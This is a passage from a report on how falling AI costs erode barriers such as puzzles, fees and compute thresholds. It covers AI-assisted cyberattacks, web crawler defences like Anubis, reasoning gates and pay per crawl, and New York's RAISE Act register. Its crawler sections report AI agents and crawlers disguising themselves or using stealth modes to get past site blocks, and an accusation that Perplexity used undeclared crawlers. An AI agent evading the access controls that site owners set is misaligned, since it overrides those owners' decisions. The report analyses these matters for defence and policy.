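The research group Epoch AI estimates a faster decline. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of a given benchmark score (a result on a standard test) falls 13-fold a year, or about 47 per cent a quarter. For five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess, Epoch AI worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates over three years. The price fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

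At the average rate of decline, an AI task that costs $1 today will cost about 8 cents in a year and 0.6 cents in two. Some prices have fallen much faster. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, whereas at the average rate it would still have cost about 0.6 cents. The speed depends partly on how new the ability is. Prices fall 75-fold a year when AI first reaches a score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

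*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline across the whole market. List prices per unit of text, adjusted for ability, fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95 per cent confidence interval, 10 to 59 per cent), but did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhu also could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen, but the task data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest at each level, too few to test the 13-fold figure.

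Epoch AI's measure is more relevant to a barrier than the market average, because someone who wants to send a thousand careless reports will look for the cheapest model that can write them. Zhu found that the list price of any one model falls by only 7 per cent a year. Nearly all the savings come from switching to new models that do more for a similar price, and a mass sender has more reason to switch than someone who writes one letter a month.

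However, finished work can require more than a benchmark measures. A usable report may take several attempts and a person to check it, and the cost of that person's time doesn't fall 13-fold each year.

### How soon a barrier gives way

Without a fee, the expected prize in the participation rule, *p* · *v*, only has to cover the cost, *c*. If the cost falls *k*-fold a year and the expected prize stays the same, the barrier lasts

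log(*c* ÷ (*p* · *v*)) ÷ log(*k*) years.

Suppose a careless finder of software flaws has an expected prize of $5 per report, and an AI system that can write such a report costs $40 to run today, as much as the finder's time used to cost. The barrier fails when the cost of running the system drops to $5.

| What the cost follows | Fall per year | Time until $40 becomes $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest adequate model, newly reached ability | 75-fold | 6 months |
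| Cheapest adequate model, average | 13-fold | 10 months |
| Gundlach's range for a given score | 5- to 10-fold | 11 to 16 months |
| Cheapest adequate model, two-year-old ability | 4.7-fold | 16 months |
| Market-wide list prices | 1.7-fold | 4 years |

The barrier may actually last less time than this, because newer models may also raise the finder's chance of winning. How long it lasts is also hard to predict, since prices fall in steps when cheap models come out. Half of the decline that Zhu measured happened in two months, February and September 2025. If an institution reviews its rules once a year, a barrier that works in January could stop working by March, well before the next review.

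### Why puzzles and fees hold up better

Better AI doesn't reduce the number of attempts needed to solve a hash puzzle such as hashcash, so only the price of each operation matters. Roodman and Bye estimate that AI prices fall six times as fast as computing prices, measured on a logarithmic scale. Computing therefore gets about 1.5 times cheaper each year, since six falls of that size multiply to the roughly 13-fold annual fall in AI prices.

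| | Today | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI task of fixed difficulty | $1 | 8 cents | 0.6 cents | 0.05 cents |
| Hash puzzle of fixed difficulty | $1 | 65 cents | 43 cents | 28 cents |
| Fee in money | $1 | $1 | $1 | $1 |

The puzzle figures are based on ordinary computers. Chips built only for hashing, like those bitcoin miners use, can make a puzzle far cheaper to solve for whoever owns them.

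A fee in money loses value only through inflation, though that can add up, as it did for the US patent office before 1982. As AI gets cheaper, the fee becomes almost the whole barrier. If an AI task costs $1 and submitting the result costs another $1, the fee is half the barrier. A year later it is 93 per cent, and after two years over 99 per cent. Mistakes in setting the fee then matter more, because a journal that charges too little can no longer rely on the effort of preparing a submission to discourage some hopeless papers.

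### How expensive abilities spread

The cost of computing also holds back people who would use AI to do harm. As with the cost of drafting a patent application, nobody set it for that purpose. Pilz and colleagues examine what happens to this barrier as training costs fall. They describe an access effect, in which more people can afford to train a model with a given ability, and a performance effect, in which everyone gets a better model for the same money.

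Suppose a model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million to train today, and the cost falls tenfold every two years. That is about how fast the cost of matching GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, fell in the two years after its release.

| | Today | In 4 years | In 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of training a model with the ability | $100 million | $1 million | $10,000 |
| Who can afford it | A leading developer | Also a small company | Also an individual |
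| What the leader's $100 million would have cost to match today | $100 million | $10 billion | $1 trillion |

Dangerous abilities therefore tend to appear first at the companies that spend most, and reach others later. By the time an individual can train a model with these abilities, the leading developer has a far more powerful one. The leader gets further ahead if it raises its spending or keeps its best methods secret. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the biggest spenders addresses the most severe risks, at least for a time. Legal compute thresholds rest on the same reasoning.

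The leading AI companies have since raised their spending. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the best available models also rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because those models are larger and reason for longer. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a version of its o3 model on one set of reasoning puzzles. Cost can therefore be a barrier to using an ability when it is new, but that is also when its price falls fastest.

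Training costs may also be falling faster than in the table. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that better methods cut the cost of matching an existing model by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, though its author's overall view is closer to 20. At a factor of 20 a year, the cost would fall from $100 million to $10,000 in about three years instead of eight.

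Most people don't have to train a model. If a developer releases one publicly, anyone can copy it, and the developer can no longer charge for its use, set rules or take it back. Thieves could also steal a private model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are at most a year behind the best models of any kind. The comparison uses general benchmarks, so a particular dangerous ability could spread faster or more slowly. But the individual in the table probably wouldn't have to wait eight years, or even three.

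The leaders' advantage protects other people only if the leaders can use it for defence. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a developer with a stronger model could find and fix software flaws before people with weaker models exploit them. This may not work in biology, because even an excellent model might not find a cure for something that a weaker one helped to design. The advantage also shrinks once further improvement in an ability adds little. Programs that read handwritten digits, for instance, have been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so spending more on them hardly helps.

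### Attackers with cheap or stolen access

Cyberattacks are an example of what can happen when this barrier falls. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed attackers' lower costs largely to widely available attack software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to companies' AI models without permission.

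The participation rule explains why lower costs would bring more attacks even if attackers learned nothing new. Suppose an attack on a small firm takes $1,000 worth of AI use and earns $100 on average, so no attacker motivated by money would attempt it. If the price falls 13-fold a year, the attack becomes profitable in about 11 months, even though the firm's defences are no worse than before. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, similarly said that attackers could now find and exploit at scale the weaknesses that organisations had previously tolerated.

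The NCSC did not estimate how much of the rise was due to lower costs. The attack software also works faster and searches more thoroughly than people, which would attract attackers at any price. But the agency said none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

Illegal resale weakens the barrier differently from open models, because a reseller trading in stolen accounts can undercut any official price while someone else pays the bill. Spammers likewise used hijacked computers at their owners' expense. Even if AI companies stopped cutting their prices, costs would not necessarily rise for attackers who buy from these resellers.

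The leading models have continued to improve, which fits the argument that the leaders advance while older abilities spread. On December 1, 2026, the NCSC warned of "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). It is less certain that defenders will benefit first. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences aren't yet reliable enough.

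### Raising the requirement or charging money

An institution that uses puzzles can make them harder as computing gets cheaper. Since each additional zero doubles the work in hashcash, adding one about every 20 months would keep the cost steady. The harder puzzles burden people who keep their computers for a long time. If a puzzle takes a new computer ten seconds today, the puzzle that replaces it in five years will take that same computer about 85 seconds.

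Keeping pace with falling computing costs is much harder when the barrier is work that AI can do, such as filling in a long form. If costs fell at the average rate, the institution would have to make the form 13 times as long every year to keep the cost of an AI-written answer steady. A two-page form would grow to 26 pages after one year and 338 after two. Applicants using AI would pay no more than before, but those writing without it would give up, and someone would have to read the longer answers.

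The institution would also have to choose which price to follow. If it raised a requirement 13-fold a year but its users' costs fell only as fast as Zhu's market-wide prices, meeting the requirement would cost them about 60 times as much after two years. Even the price of a single chip is uncertain. In October 2026, Nvidia's H100 rented for $2.74 an hour according to an index of actual rentals, while the median advertised rate was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026).

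Charging money avoids most of this. If the cost of an AI task falls from $1 to 8 cents, a 92-cent fee restores the old total for people who use AI. Someone who writes without AI also pays the 92 cents, though their work is as hard as before, and the fee is harder on people with little money. The institution can limit this burden by charging less than the full drop in cost when a smaller fee is enough. The software company, for instance, needs a fee of only about $5 to deter the careless finder, although AI saved that finder almost $40 per report.

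Neither remedy works against the attackers, because they don't submit anything to an institution that could charge them. A government could tax the use of AI models, but the tax would miss people who run open models on their own computers or buy from illegal resellers. Students and small businesses with ordinary accounts would pay it. Pilz and colleagues want leading developers to test their models for dangerous abilities and share what they find with governments, so that others can prepare before those abilities spread. For abilities that reach home computers as quickly as Epoch AI's comparison suggests, organisations would have a year or less to fix the weaknesses that attackers could use.

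## Can computing puzzles or payments control AI agents' access to websites?

Every page on a website comes from the site's server, so the owner can require something from a visiting program before the server replies. Someone who runs an AI model at home, by contrast, doesn't go through any institution that could charge for it. Site owners are now trying computing puzzles and payments, the two barriers that engineers once proposed for email.

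### What automated visitors cost a site

Crawlers are programs that fetch web pages in bulk, often to train AI models or build search indexes. People normally send about one request a second to the Duke University Libraries catalogue, which stopped working when crawlers pushed the rate above 40. The crawlers imitated ordinary browsers, used thousands of internet addresses and took up any capacity the libraries added. *Library IT vs. the AI bots* (Panitch, 2025) reports that heavy traffic in December 2024 repeatedly shut students and staff out of the University of North Carolina's catalogue. In a survey of 43 galleries, libraries, archives and museums, 39 reported a recent rise in traffic, and 27 of those had identified AI bots as the cause, according to NISO (2025), a standards organisation for libraries and publishers.

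Some of this traffic is worth little even to the companies that send it. A library catalogue can generate an almost endless number of links, and a crawler may try to follow them all. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects more than a fifth of all websites, finds that over half of the crawling by well-behaved bots goes to pages that haven't changed since the last visit (Conroy, 2026, *Making AI search smarter*). As with pharmacy spam, a very low price should be enough to stop such requests.

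Sites also lose readers when an AI system uses their pages to answer a question and the person who asked never visits. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) compares how many pages each company's crawlers fetch for every visitor the company sends back. In mid-2026 the figure was about five for Google, close to 1,000 for OpenAI and just under 2,000 for Anthropic. These numbers come from Cloudflare, which sells tools for controlling crawlers, and they may overstate the imbalance because many visits from apps go uncounted.

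Blocking every automated visitor would stop even an AI assistant that is comparing printers for one person, and Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* that it harms accessibility tools. Blocking can also reduce readership. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) compares changes in traffic at news sites that did and didn't block AI bots, and finds that large publishers lost traffic by blocking them. Google's crawler is especially hard to refuse because it collects pages for both search and AI, and Google supplies about 88 per cent of the visitors referred to sites, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear (2026) in *Content Independence Day, one year on*.

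A useful barrier would stop a crawler from fetching a million pages its operator hardly needs but let an assistant read five pages for its user.

### What a puzzle costs a crawler

Anubis is free software that site owners install in front of their pages. It sends a new visitor's browser a hash puzzle like the one in hashcash, and solving it gives the visitor access for a week. By default, the browser must find a hash that begins with 16 zero bits, which takes 65,536 (2¹⁶) attempts on average.

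In his blog post *Anubis* (2025), the security researcher Tavis Ormandy estimated how much computing a crawler would need to get into every website that used Anubis. He assumed one site for each of the project's 11,508 stars, which are bookmarks from users of the code-sharing site GitHub. Solving a puzzle for each site would take about 754 million hashes in total. A free virtual machine, which is a small share of a computer in a Google data centre, can compute about 2 million hashes a second, so it would need about six minutes to get a week's access to all the sites. Ormandy estimates that the computing would cost less than a cent a month until several million sites used Anubis.

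The number of stars is only a stand-in for the number of sites, but even with 100 times as many sites, the same free machine would need just ten hours a week.

The weekly pass weakens the barrier further because it covers any number of pages. A crawler that fetches a million pages from one site in a week solves only one puzzle, as does a person who reads a single page, whereas hashcash requires a spammer to solve one for each email. Even if Anubis required a puzzle for every page, the free machine could solve a million in under nine hours.

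Making the puzzles harder causes the same problem as it did with email. If the hash had to begin with 32 zeros, one puzzle would take Ormandy's machine 34 minutes. A company could still get into all 11,508 sites in a day with 273 such machines, but few people would wait half an hour to look up a library book. Ormandy found that even the default setting had filled the project's forums with complaints from people with slow or limited devices.

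### Why traffic fell anyway

Some sites that installed Anubis nevertheless report large improvements. Duke began using it in June 2025 and noticed that its websites responded much faster, though it gives no before-and-after traffic figures. In a forum discussion of *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*, one operator of the journal platform Journal.fi reported a 60 to 70 per cent fall in traffic and no complaints from blocked users, though some may have given up without complaining. The platform's journals now have to explain their lower visitor numbers when they apply for funding.

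Duke's explanation for the improvement is that Anubis delivers its puzzle in JavaScript, which web browsers run but many crawlers don't. A program that only downloads a page's text never attempts the puzzle, so it is blocked however little computing the solution would require. A trivial sum in JavaScript might therefore stop the same crawlers. Site owners could test this by making the puzzle much easier and checking whether the traffic returns.

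An experiment from early 2026, reported by Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, supports Duke's explanation. They set up test websites with different defences and sent 12 kinds of automated visitor to them. Anubis stopped all three simple download tools but admitted every program that controlled a real browser, including all six AI agents. The download tools also identified themselves by name, which Anubis checks, so their inability to run JavaScript may not be the only reason they failed. Fayolle and colleagues add that Anubis's documentation acknowledges the limits of puzzles and recommends combining them with stronger methods, such as fingerprinting, which identifies software from technical details of its browser and connection.

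Detection can still raise a crawler's costs a little. Companies like simple download tools because these tools need far less computing than a full browser, and a crawler that switches to browsers loses that saving. Solving the puzzle adds almost nothing to the cost of running the browser.

The larger problem is that Anubis sorts visitors by their software, which is weak evidence of their purpose. Fayolle and colleagues found that assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini usually fetch pages with simple downloads. Anubis would therefore probably stop an assistant fetching one page for one person, but admit an agent that uses a browser to copy the whole site. OAPEN, a library of open-access books, addresses this with a list of bots it allows, such as search engines and scholarly indexes. People can also fail the test. Duke warns that visitors with older browsers, or with JavaScript or cookies turned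 off, are at greater risk, and says that staff usually answer problem reports within five working days.

### Puzzles that use up tokens

Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates*, propose a puzzle that costs an AI agent more than processor time. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and their providers charge by the token. A puzzle that takes a lot of reasoning therefore costs the agent's operator money. Kumar and colleagues set out four criteria for such puzzles:

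- **Computational asymmetry:** Solving a puzzle costs much more than creating and checking it.
- **Scalability:** A site can cheaply produce billions of different puzzles.
- **Robustness:** Nobody can get past them cheaply with a web search, specialised software or low-paid workers, and checking the answers doesn't open the server to attack.
- **Compatibility:** The site can adjust the difficulty, and the puzzles work for agents that read only text or use small models, so that welcome visitors can get in.

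By these criteria, hash puzzles fail on robustness because attackers can solve them cheaply with graphics chips or hijacked computers. They also fail on compatibility because some agents can't run the necessary software. Programming exercises are risky because the site would have to run a stranger's code to check the answer.

Kumar and colleagues' own design, the "reasoning gate", gives visitors a series of clues and asks for the word spelled by the first letters of the answers. In an easy example, one clue describes an epic about the siege of Troy, and the answer, *Iliad*, supplies the "i" in "isles". Harder puzzles have longer words and clues from more specialised fields. A language model writes the puzzles in advance, so when a visitor arrives the server only has to pick one and compare the visitor's answer with the stored word.

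The largest measured gap between the tokens used to create a puzzle and those used to solve one was 9.2-fold. OpenAI's o3-mini used about 4,900 tokens to create a puzzle from the hardest set, and DeepSeek R1 used about 46,000 to solve one. The average gap among models designed for step-by-step reasoning was 6.4-fold. Both figures are much smaller than the 65,536-fold gap for one of Anubis's hash puzzles.

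This comparison counts tokens, but the difference in money depends on what each side pays per token. If both models cost $1 per million tokens, creating a puzzle costs half a cent and solving it costs 4.6 cents. If the visitor finds an equally good model at a tenth of the price, solving also costs about half a cent. The site could switch to a cheaper model too, but weaker models write more puzzles with no solution. Of every 100 puzzles GPT-4o wrote, 46 had no solution, compared with four for o3-mini and none for the stronger o3.

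A hostile visitor could also request puzzles and never answer them. If the site never reused a puzzle, a million abandoned requests would waste $4,900 of puzzles at these prices and cost the visitor almost nothing. Reusing puzzles would avoid the waste but let crawlers share the answers. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that puzzles still cost more to create than they would like, and expect large companies to supply them to smaller sites.

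### Who gets through a reasoning gate?

Kumar and colleagues also tested the puzzles on ten people and on AI agents. Some agents used the website as a person would, and others connected directly through a programming interface.

| Visitor | Attempts that succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| People without internet access | 2 of 10 | 11 min 30 s |
| People with internet access | 6 of 10 | 11 min |
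| Agent on the website, using o3-mini | 10 of 10 | 2 min 35 s |
| Agent on the website, using o3 | 10 of 10 | 4 min 50 s |
| Agent with a direct connection, using o3-mini | 10 of 10 | 30 s |
| Agent with a direct connection, using o3 | 10 of 10 | 17 s |

People took about 11 minutes and solved only some of the puzzles, while agents on the website solved all of them in two to five minutes. Kumar and colleagues count this as a success because a crawler's operator can't hire people to solve the puzzles cheaply. But the puzzles also burden an ordinary reader far more than the agent they are meant to slow down. For someone whose time is worth $15 an hour, 11 minutes cost $2.75, about 60 times the 4.6 cents in the example. Kumar and colleagues would let people skip the puzzles by logging in or verifying themselves through their device. The site would then need a reliable way to recognise people,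 and a site that had one could control agents without puzzles.

Newer models make puzzles a weaker barrier. If the price of a given ability falls 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the 4.6-cent puzzle will cost about a third of a cent to solve after one year and 0.03 cents after two. The site can respond with harder puzzles, but these shut out agents that run on small, cheap models first. On the hardest examples in Kumar and colleagues' tests, o3 solved 30 per cent, while o3-mini and GPT-4o solved none. A company that wants a million pages can pay for the best model, but a free assistant that reads one recipe for its user probably can't.

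Like Anubis, a reasoning gate may let a visitor who solves one puzzle browse for the rest of the session. A crawler could then spread the 4.6-cent cost of solving it over thousands of pages. Requiring a puzzle on every page would prevent this, but an agent would have to spend minutes on each page of an ordinary website.

### How a crawler pays for a page

Payment doesn't require anyone to waste computing, and the site earns something. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes a system that the company began testing with selected customers in July 2025. It works as follows:

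1. A crawler's operator registers with Cloudflare and publishes a cryptographic key. The crawler signs each request, and Cloudflare uses the key to check who sent it.
2. The crawler asks for a page.
3. If the site charges for it, Cloudflare replies with the web's standard code 402, "Payment Required", and the price.
4. The crawler repeats the request and agrees to the price. It can save this step by stating the most it will pay in its first request.
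5. Cloudflare delivers the page and records the charge.
6. Cloudflare adds up the charges, bills the crawler's operator and pays the site.

The signature stops a crawler from running up charges in someone else's name. According to Cloudflare (2025), since December 2025 it must also cover the price, so that nobody can alter the amount in transit. Registered crawlers can now download a list of the sites that charge instead of finding out one request at a time.

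A site owner can let each crawler in for free, charge it or block it. At launch, the owner could set only one price for the whole site. Charging a crawler whose operator has no payment account effectively blocks it, but the crawler also receives a notice that it could pay for access.

Default settings matter because many website owners never change them. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI training crawlers on new sites unless the owner chose otherwise. A year later, Lee and Becker (2026), in *Your site, your rules*, announced new defaults for sites that join from September 15, 2026. The new defaults divide AI visitors into three groups: search crawlers, which build an index; training crawlers, which collect text for models; and agents, which act for a person, usually in real time. They admit search crawlers but block training crawlers and agents from pages with advertisements, because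 the owner meant those pages for people to read. For customers who block training, the rules also block crawlers used for both training and search, including Google's. Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* notes that the defaults also cover new websites from existing customers.

These defaults make the problem with blanket blocking more common. A person's assistant may read a shop's pages but not a newspaper's, unless the newspaper changes the setting. This may suit both owners, because the shop can still make a sale when an assistant visits, while a newspaper that depends on advertising earns nothing from a visitor that doesn't look at advertisements. But a reader who wants an article can't get it through their assistant.

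Chowdhury's proposal would let sites set terms without going through Cloudflare. The owner would publish a file called terms.txt listing who may fetch which pages, for what purpose and at what price. A news site could admit search crawlers and archives free, charge for training, and admit its subscribers' assistants. A visitor would sign its request together with its stated purpose, and the site would return a signed receipt with the page. In Chowdhury's tests, these checks added less than a thousandth of a second per request. He has built only a prototype and has not tried it on real traffic.

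### Two cents a page

Suppose a site charges $0.02 a page. An assistant that reads five pages about printers costs its user 10 cents, while a crawl of a million pages costs $20,000. The table compares these fees with the puzzles. Computing times are for Ormandy's free machine, and each word puzzle takes 46,000 tokens, priced at $1 per million.

| Barrier | Assistant reads 5 pages | Crawler fetches 1 million pages in a week |
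|---|---|---|
| Anubis, one puzzle a week | 0.03 seconds of computing | 0.03 seconds of computing |
| Hash puzzle on every page | 0.2 seconds of computing | 8.7 hours of computing |
| One word puzzle per visit | 4.6 cents | 4.6 cents |
| Word puzzle on every page | 23 cents | $46,000 |
| Word puzzle on every page, after a 13-fold price fall | 1.8 cents | $3,500 |
| Payment of $0.02 a page | 10 cents | $20,000 |

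An AI agent's bill rises with the number of pages it visits only if the site charges for each page. Charging money per page doesn't make anyone wait, and it remains effective as AI gets cheaper.

If the million pages are worth half a cent each to a company that trains models, it will pay up to $5,000 to crawl them and will give up the crawl if the fee is $20,000. If half of the pages haven't changed since its last visit, skipping them would cut the $20,000 fee by half, which gives the company a reason to find out which pages have changed before fetching them again.

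The price can also stop visits that people want. An assistant may read dozens of pages to answer one question. Someone who asks ten questions a day, at ten pages each, would run up $60 a month in page charges, three times the price of a $20 subscription. The AI company would then have to raise its price, or have the assistant read fewer pages or avoid sites that charge. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards an Agent-First Web* that an agent should pay what the person it represents would pay, and they reject a charge on every request. Under that rule, an assistant would pay nothing for pages that are free to people and would use its user's subscription for the rest.

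A non-profit archive would have to pay the same $20,000 as the training company, although its copy may benefit many people and earn the archive nothing. A website owner can exempt the archives it knows about. But an owner that wants revenue has little reason to look for other archives, because failing to exempt one mainly harms future readers.

### What do publishers earn?

Interest in charging is much better documented than actual sales. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, but most were negotiated individually and don't show what a single page is worth. Chowdhury still lists pay per crawl as a test version in September 2026. The number of sites that set a price would also be a poor measure of sales, because the "charge" setting blocks any crawler that hasn't agreed to pay.

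*Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (Archer, Ghili and Haghpanah, 2026) tested pricing methods on 8,939 articles from HardwareLuxx, a German technology site. The study had to assume what buyers would pay, so it valued each article at $0.004 for every time AI crawlers had viewed it, or 40 cents for an article with 100 views. In simulated sales of the articles set aside for testing, a single price earned $160. A program that read the articles and learned separate prices for different kinds earned $264, or 65 per cent more. The dollar amounts depend on the assumed value per view, but the comparison suggests that one price for a whole site, as in Cloudflare's first version, can earn much less than separate prices would.

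The number of fetches may also be a poor measure of a page's value. Conroy points out that an AI system may cite a page in thousands of answers after a crawler fetches it once, while crawlers fetch other pages repeatedly that never appear in an answer. At $0.02 a fetch, a page fetched once and used in 10,000 answers would earn $0.02, while a page fetched 1,000 times and never used would earn $20.

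For this reason Cloudflare is changing the system to pay publishers when their content is used. Conroy calls it an experiment. In one version, the search company Ceramic.ai pays when a publisher's page appears in its results. This payment better reflects the page's value, but the publisher has to rely on the AI company's own count of its answers. A crawler that takes a million pages and uses none of them would also pay nothing, so charging for use does not reduce the load on the server.

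### Crawlers that don't identify themselves

Charging for access works only on crawlers that identify themselves. A crawler that poses as a person's browser gets the page free, because the site doesn't charge people. The crawlers that overwhelmed Duke's catalogue already disguised themselves this way, even though they had no fee to avoid.

The cost of disguising a crawler limits how much a site can charge. Suppose it costs $500 to disguise a crawl of a million pages, including the rental of many internet addresses. A company that cares only about money will pay at most $500 for access, or a twentieth of a cent per page. If the site charges $0.02 a page, the company saves $19,500 by disguising its crawler. A higher price raises revenue only from honest companies and puts them at a disadvantage against dishonest ones. To collect the higher price from dishonest companies too, the site has to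 make disguise more expensive, which requires detecting disguised crawlers.

Well-known companies have more to lose, because a crawler that breaks Cloudflare's rules can lose its "verified" status and, with it, access to many of the websites Cloudflare protects. Lee and Becker call this "a deterrent with teeth", though it may not always be enough. Chowdhury recounts that in August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers on sites that had refused its declared crawler.

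Detection has improved as well. Fayolle and colleagues combined details of connections and browsers to distinguish all six AI agents they tested from people and from one another. Agents with a "stealth" mode were often easier to detect because their disguises produced unusual combinations of these details. But the test was controlled and used known agents, which their developers can change.

### Limits tied to an identity

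A website that can reliably identify who operates a crawler or assistant could set a quota for each operator instead of charging. Web Bot Auth, the signing method that Cloudflare's system uses, lets any website check which operator sent a request. In September 2026, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, adopted a draft of it. Duke asks crawlers to wait at least ten seconds between requests. At that rate, an assistant reads five pages in under a minute, while a crawl of a million pages takes 116 days. The limit protects the server from a sudden surge of requests without charging the assistant's user.

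If a million people use the same assistant, it becomes useless on a site that limits its operator to one request every ten seconds. Chowdhury proposes a token that shows an agent is acting for a particular user without revealing the user's name. The site could then give each user a separate allowance. But a crawler's operator could invent 10,000 users to get 10,000 allowances, so the site has to trust whoever issues the tokens to check that the users are real.

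A signature also doesn't show what the visitor will do with the page. An operator can give its real name, say that it is fetching a page for a user, and then train a model on that page. Chowdhury accepts that no web protocol can prevent this. The receipts only make it easier to hold a named company to its promises.

A signature also doesn't show what kind of program sent a request. Xu and Li (2026) point out in *Proof-of-Agentness* that a simple script can use an agent's identity to send junk in bulk. They propose adding a short reading test, where the visitor answers a question about a passage the site has filled with random names and facts. Eight language models answered 96.5 per cent of these questions correctly and used 1,647 tokens on average, which would cost about a sixth of a cent at $1 per million tokens. The low cost is an advantage because the test is meant to show that a language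 model took part, but the test wouldn't deter a company willing to run one.

A site could state its rules more precisely for operators that want to cooperate. Marro and colleagues propose a file that specifies which buttons agents may press, how often they may post and when a person must confirm an action. An airline could let an assistant check for seats but require its user to approve the booking. Like terms.txt, the file cannot stop an agent that ignores it, but it would let site owners focus on blocking agents that break the rules.

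Identity schemes can also shut out legitimate users. A student who writes a small research crawler may not have the time to register with every gatekeeper. Lee and Becker concede that their system of trust may not extend beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable". A site can reduce this harm by requiring a signature only for visits that use a lot of server resources. A library, for example, could leave its book records open to everyone and require a signature or a login for search results, where crawlers can follow links endlessly.

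## Could fees or compute thresholds screen who registers an AI model?

Because a company can train an AI model without asking the government for anything, some governments require developers to identify themselves. From January 1, 2027, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires the largest developers to register with the state and pay a share of the cost of regulating them. Registration has already opened, and in November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

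### What a register is for

A regulator can use a register to find out who is building powerful models, whom to contact when one causes harm, and whom to fine for breaking the rules. New York requires fairly little information. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the law's section on registration, a company files a "disclosure statement" with its business names, addresses, main owners and three people to contact. It renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the details change. The state publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

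A registration fee can reduce risk only if it makes someone give up a dangerous model. If the fee deters a developer from registering but not from building the model, the regulator gains nothing and doesn't learn who the developer is or how to contact them. Submission fees help journals because reviewers are scarce and the fees keep hopeless manuscripts away, but a register has no such shortage because nobody has to judge whether a company deserves a place on it.

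### What New York requires, and of whom

The law applies to frontier models, which New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) describes as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model). If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, reaching 10²⁶ would take about 69 million chip-hours. At the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 an hour, that would cost roughly $190 million.

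Anyone who trains such a model must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state within 72 hours about any critical safety incident, such as losing control of a model in a way that injures someone. "Large frontier developers", whose combined annual revenue with affiliated companies exceeds $500 million, must also register, publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their own models internally. Companies that only use or build on other developers' models have none of these duties, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

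### How New York sets the charge

The statute instructs the state's Department of Financial Services to charge large developers "in pro rata shares" for all the direct and indirect costs of administering the law. It names no amount and doesn't define "pro rata". The simplest reading is an equal split:

*share* = *cost of administering the law* ÷ *number of registered developers*

If the work cost $5 million a year and ten companies registered, each would pay $500,000. If only five registered, each would pay $1 million, even though their models would be no more dangerous. The actual bill may start out small, since the office that runs the register made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

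The department could also charge companies according to how much supervision they need, as it does with cryptocurrency firms. Each of those firms pays an amount based on the value of its transactions and of the assets it holds for customers, and the firms split the remaining costs equally, according to Mondaq's *What New York Virtual Currency Licensees Should Know*. If $3 million of the $5 million went to supervising particular AI companies, the ten companies would each owe $200,000 for the rest, and a company that took up a fifth of that supervision would owe another $600,000.

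Either formula produces a cost-recovery fee. Even $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a registered company's revenue, so no company of that size would abandon a frontier model to avoid the fee.

### Why revenue replaced training costs

The version of the law that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 didn't mention revenue. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), it covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It also covered models made by knowledge distillation (using a large model to train a smaller one) if the computing cost more than $5 million. A "large developer" was one that had spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models.

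Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine quotes her objection that it would burden large models "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed in March 2026 adopted California's existing definitions, including the revenue test. So the main reason for the change was to give developers the same definitions in both states.

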